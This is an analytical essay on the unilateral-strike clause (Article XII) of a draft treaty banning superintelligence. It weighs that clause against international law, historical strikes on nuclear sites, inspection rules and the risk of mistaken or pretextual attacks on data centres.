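The acting member must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, but it can wait until "security permits", so a cyberattack might stay secret for years. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can call for sanctions on the member or make it give up AI hardware. But the US and China each have a veto on the council, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 review the action by majority vote and report to all members, so the US could lose a vote on its own strike.

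A member could act against a training run that falls short of superintelligence. Under Article II of the Scher draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. The ban begins at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that. A member could therefore treat an unauthorised training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's as an attempt to build superintelligence, though bombing would be hard to defend as a proportionate response.

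### Why the draft needs such a clause

Suppose the US suspects that China is hiding 10,000 H100 chips. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the US complaint and five days to explain itself. The US can then request a surprise inspection. If the council approves, China must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but China can veto both the inspection and any call for sanctions. Article XII gives the US another option if China uses its veto.

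The drafters also stress speed. At the efficiency they assume, 10,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit in about 28 hours, well before China's time to explain ran out. But the drafters deliberately set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous with current methods. The same chips would need nearly four months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which leaves time to inspect if the council allows it. In this example, the veto is a bigger problem than the delay. That could change, because 100,000 chips would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 12 days, and better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability.

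Scher and colleagues also argue that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. Other treaties omit this point, but Scher and colleagues would write it down, hoping to deter violators and put some limits on members that would act anyway.

### Would the target hold its fire?

Under Article XII, members promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. This promise is supposed to keep a strike from becoming a war, because the target would accept the loss of its chips and its allies would stay out.

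The promise covers only actions that meet the article's conditions. A government whose data centre has just been destroyed will say that the action didn't meet them, and it might be right. It would have to decide whether to respond long before the council finished its review.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, argues that a government that understood the danger would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. If so, third countries might well stay calm after a strike. The argument is less reassuring about the target, because a government that shared the fear would probably not have started the run. MIRI concedes that other countries might respond to a forbidden project by racing too, if they have their own chips and doubt they can stop the project.

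Past strikes give mixed evidence on whether the target will retaliate. Iran fired missiles at Israel on the day Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and later at an American base in Qatar. Syria did not retaliate when Israel bombed a reactor there in 2007. Israel did not admit to that attack until 2018, which helped the Syrian government play it down. The public statement that Article XII requires would help other members judge a strike, but it would also make it harder for the target to play down the attack.

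### Is a training run an armed attack?

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII of the Scher draft relies on the second exception and adds that self-defence may require pre-emptive action.

States and lawyers have long disagreed about how early self-defence can begin. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015) separates anticipatory self-defence, where a state is virtually certain who will attack, when and where, from preventive self-defence, where it lacks that certainty. Many governments accept the anticipatory kind. A strike on a training run would at best be preventive, and it fits even that category badly. The drafters mainly fear that a developer will lose control of its AI by accident, so there may be no attacker. Lubin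 (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that international law neglects the stage at which states develop disruptive military technology and should be extended to cover it. Until it is, a government that bombed a laboratory to prevent an accident would have very little legal justification.

A treaty cannot make strikes on a suspected violator lawful by declaring them self-defence, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter duties override its other treaties. Members could argue instead that they had consented to the strikes in advance. A reader commenting on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay calling for a worldwide halt, objected that a treaty authorising force would be unprecedented, and that states never signed one against the spread of nuclear weapons.

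The Treaty of Guarantee of 1960 is a partial precedent from outside arms control. In it, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the constitution of newly independent Cyprus, which was also a party. Each guarantor reserved the right to act alone if they could not agree on joint action, with the "sole aim" of restoring what the treaty had set up. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in July 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Greece. Within weeks it held more than a third of the island, and its troops are still there. Cyprus denies that "action" ever included force. The case gives little support to the argument from consent, and it suggests that limits on a member's aims, like those in Article XII, may not restrain the member once its army has arrived.

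A member cannot rely on consent to justify attacking a state that has not joined the treaty. The treaty creates no duties for that state, so it cannot violate the training limits, and it has never promised not to retaliate. If a member bombed its data centre, the state could itself claim self-defence and ask its allies for help. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI wants the US and its allies to "prevent and deter" superintelligence anywhere in the world. But in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti proposes starting with bilateral agreements, which would at least secure the consent of the states that signed them.

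### Sabotage and other measures short of force

A member has more freedom to act alone if it avoids force. Visa bans are unfriendly but usually legal, so a state can impose them without showing that anyone has broken the law. The same goes for export limits, unless a trade treaty forbids them.

International law also lets a state answer another's breach with non-forcible reprisals, now usually called countermeasures. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A countermeasure must aim to bring the violator back into compliance, be proportionate, and be reversible as far as possible. The state must normally ask the violator to comply first, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. A state that acts on a mistaken suspicion has itself broken the law. Article XII is more lenient, because it requires only that a member have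 credible evidence.

Some cyber sabotage might qualify as a countermeasure. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* predicts that the vast majority of cyber operations will fall below the threshold of force, although other legal limits still apply. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, crossed the threshold, but no state has claimed that it did. By analogy, a member would have a fair legal case for interrupting a forbidden run by jamming its scheduling software, but a much weaker one for burning out the chips. A member could not justify either act as a countermeasure against a non-party, because a non-party has breached no obligation.

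### Baghdad in 1981, Fordow in 2025

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq, before it started operating. Israel claimed self-defence, but Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors. The Security Council, including the US, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The practical penalty was small. The US withheld some fighter aircraft from Israel for a few months.

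It is still unclear whether the Osirak strike slowed Iraq down. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that it prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Defenders of the strike answer that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

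Governments judged the 2025 strikes on Iran more leniently than Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, one day after the board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. The board had not found that Iran was building a weapon. The US joined nine days later and hit targets including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Russia and China condemned the attacks, but the leaders of the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and the Security Council issued no condemnation. The law on preventive strikes may have become more permissive since 1981, or Iran may have had less diplomatic support than Iraq did.

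American officials later estimated that the strikes had set Iran back by one to two years, while the head of the IAEA thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade.

A finished AI model would be even easier to move than the uranium. A government could copy it to another site in hours, so a strike would have to come before training ended. That pushes the member to act early, when its evidence is weakest. And if the target continued in secret, as Iraq did, it would spread its remaining chips over sites too small for intelligence services to find.

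### An inspection that few can stop

The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their surprise inspections, has nearly the opposite voting rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If the US and China copied this rule for their council of two, nobody would be left to vote when one accused the other, and every inspection would go ahead. The draft already caps inspections at 20 a year in each member's territory, which would limit harassment. But it also lets the accused reject individual inspectors, so the accused would have to approve them well in advance.

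If members were bound to admit inspectors, they would have much less need to act alone against each other. A government's refusal to let inspectors in would also be far better evidence than a satellite photograph.

Members might not use a better rule even if they had one. For example, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. The convention lets members punish a violator by suspending its rights, recommending sanctions or taking the case to the Security Council, but it does not give any member a right to use force.

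Some members used force anyway. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN-backed investigation into chemical attacks in Syria. The following April the US, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites before inspectors had reached the town of Douma, where a suspected chlorine attack had killed dozens of people. Investigators blamed Syria's air force in 2023, so the three governments had apparently been right. This supports Scher and colleagues' view that powerful states will act whether or not a treaty lets them, and it means that leaving out Article XII would not prevent a strike.

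### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke sabotage by its rivals, including attacks on data centres, as summarised in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each government would hold back, even without a signed agreement, because it expected its rivals to wreck its project.

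For this to work, a government has to know what would provoke an attack. A treaty can set a limit, such as 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and create a register of chips to help check compliance. Without a treaty, China has to guess whether Washington will see a large new data centre as a bid for dominance or as a cloud business. Governments could reduce the guessing by talking through emergency channels, which Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, thinks may be the minimum on which countries can agree. But a government that calls about a suspicious run also alerts the run's owner, who may then hide it.

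Hendrycks and his co-authors would also place data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Scher and colleagues chose not to require this, partly because they expect members could shut data centres down without much other damage. But after attacks on Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates in early 2026, some banks there reported outages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Separating AI chips from ordinary computers, as the Scher draft calls for, would protect the banks but not a hospital that runs a permitted AI model on those chips. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* also asks whether civilian staff at a data centre that serves an army could lose their legal protection from attack. Under the Scher draft, some of the people inside a data centre could be foreign inspectors.

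### Mistakes, pretexts and weaker states

The case for Article XII is strongest when a member is certain of the violation and the council will not act, but members would rarely be certain. Suppose intelligence agencies watch 1,000 data centres, ten of which hide a forbidden run. A warning sign, such as an odd pattern of power use, appears at nine of the ten but also at 5% of the innocent sites, or about 50. Only nine of the 59 sites with the warning sign are violators, so a member that struck all of them would be wrong about 85% of the time. If it waited for a second, independent and equally reliable sign before striking, it would still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

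Governments do sometimes attack on mistaken suspicions. In August 1998 the US destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it said was linked to nerve gas, relying largely on a soil sample, and told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence. It never proved the claim, and the next year it released the owner's frozen assets. A defender of Article XII could answer that one wrecked data centre is a small loss compared with human extinction. That is hard to dispute if the danger is as great as MIRI believes and the target doesn't retaliate, but the argument is much weaker when the suspect has nuclear weapons.

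A member could also use the clause as a pretext, for instance to cripple a commercial rival. The ban on taking territory would not cover that, and the review would happen only after the damage was done. The prospect of losing a vote in the 15-member council might restrain a middling power, but probably not the US, which ignored the trade rulings on its steel tariffs.

Article XII gives Brazil the same right to strike an American data centre as it gives the US to strike a Brazilian one, but in practice only a few states could use it. Those states could benefit from merely threatening a strike. The US might tell a smaller member that its new computing centre looked suspicious and that renting from American companies would resolve the concern. Powerful states can already make such threats, but under Article XII the smaller member would also have promised in advance not to answer a measured strike,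 even with a sanction. A state that stayed out would be just as exposed but would not have made that promise. A government that worries more about its neighbours than about superintelligence therefore has a reason not to join, which the draft's offer of supervised chips would have to outweigh.
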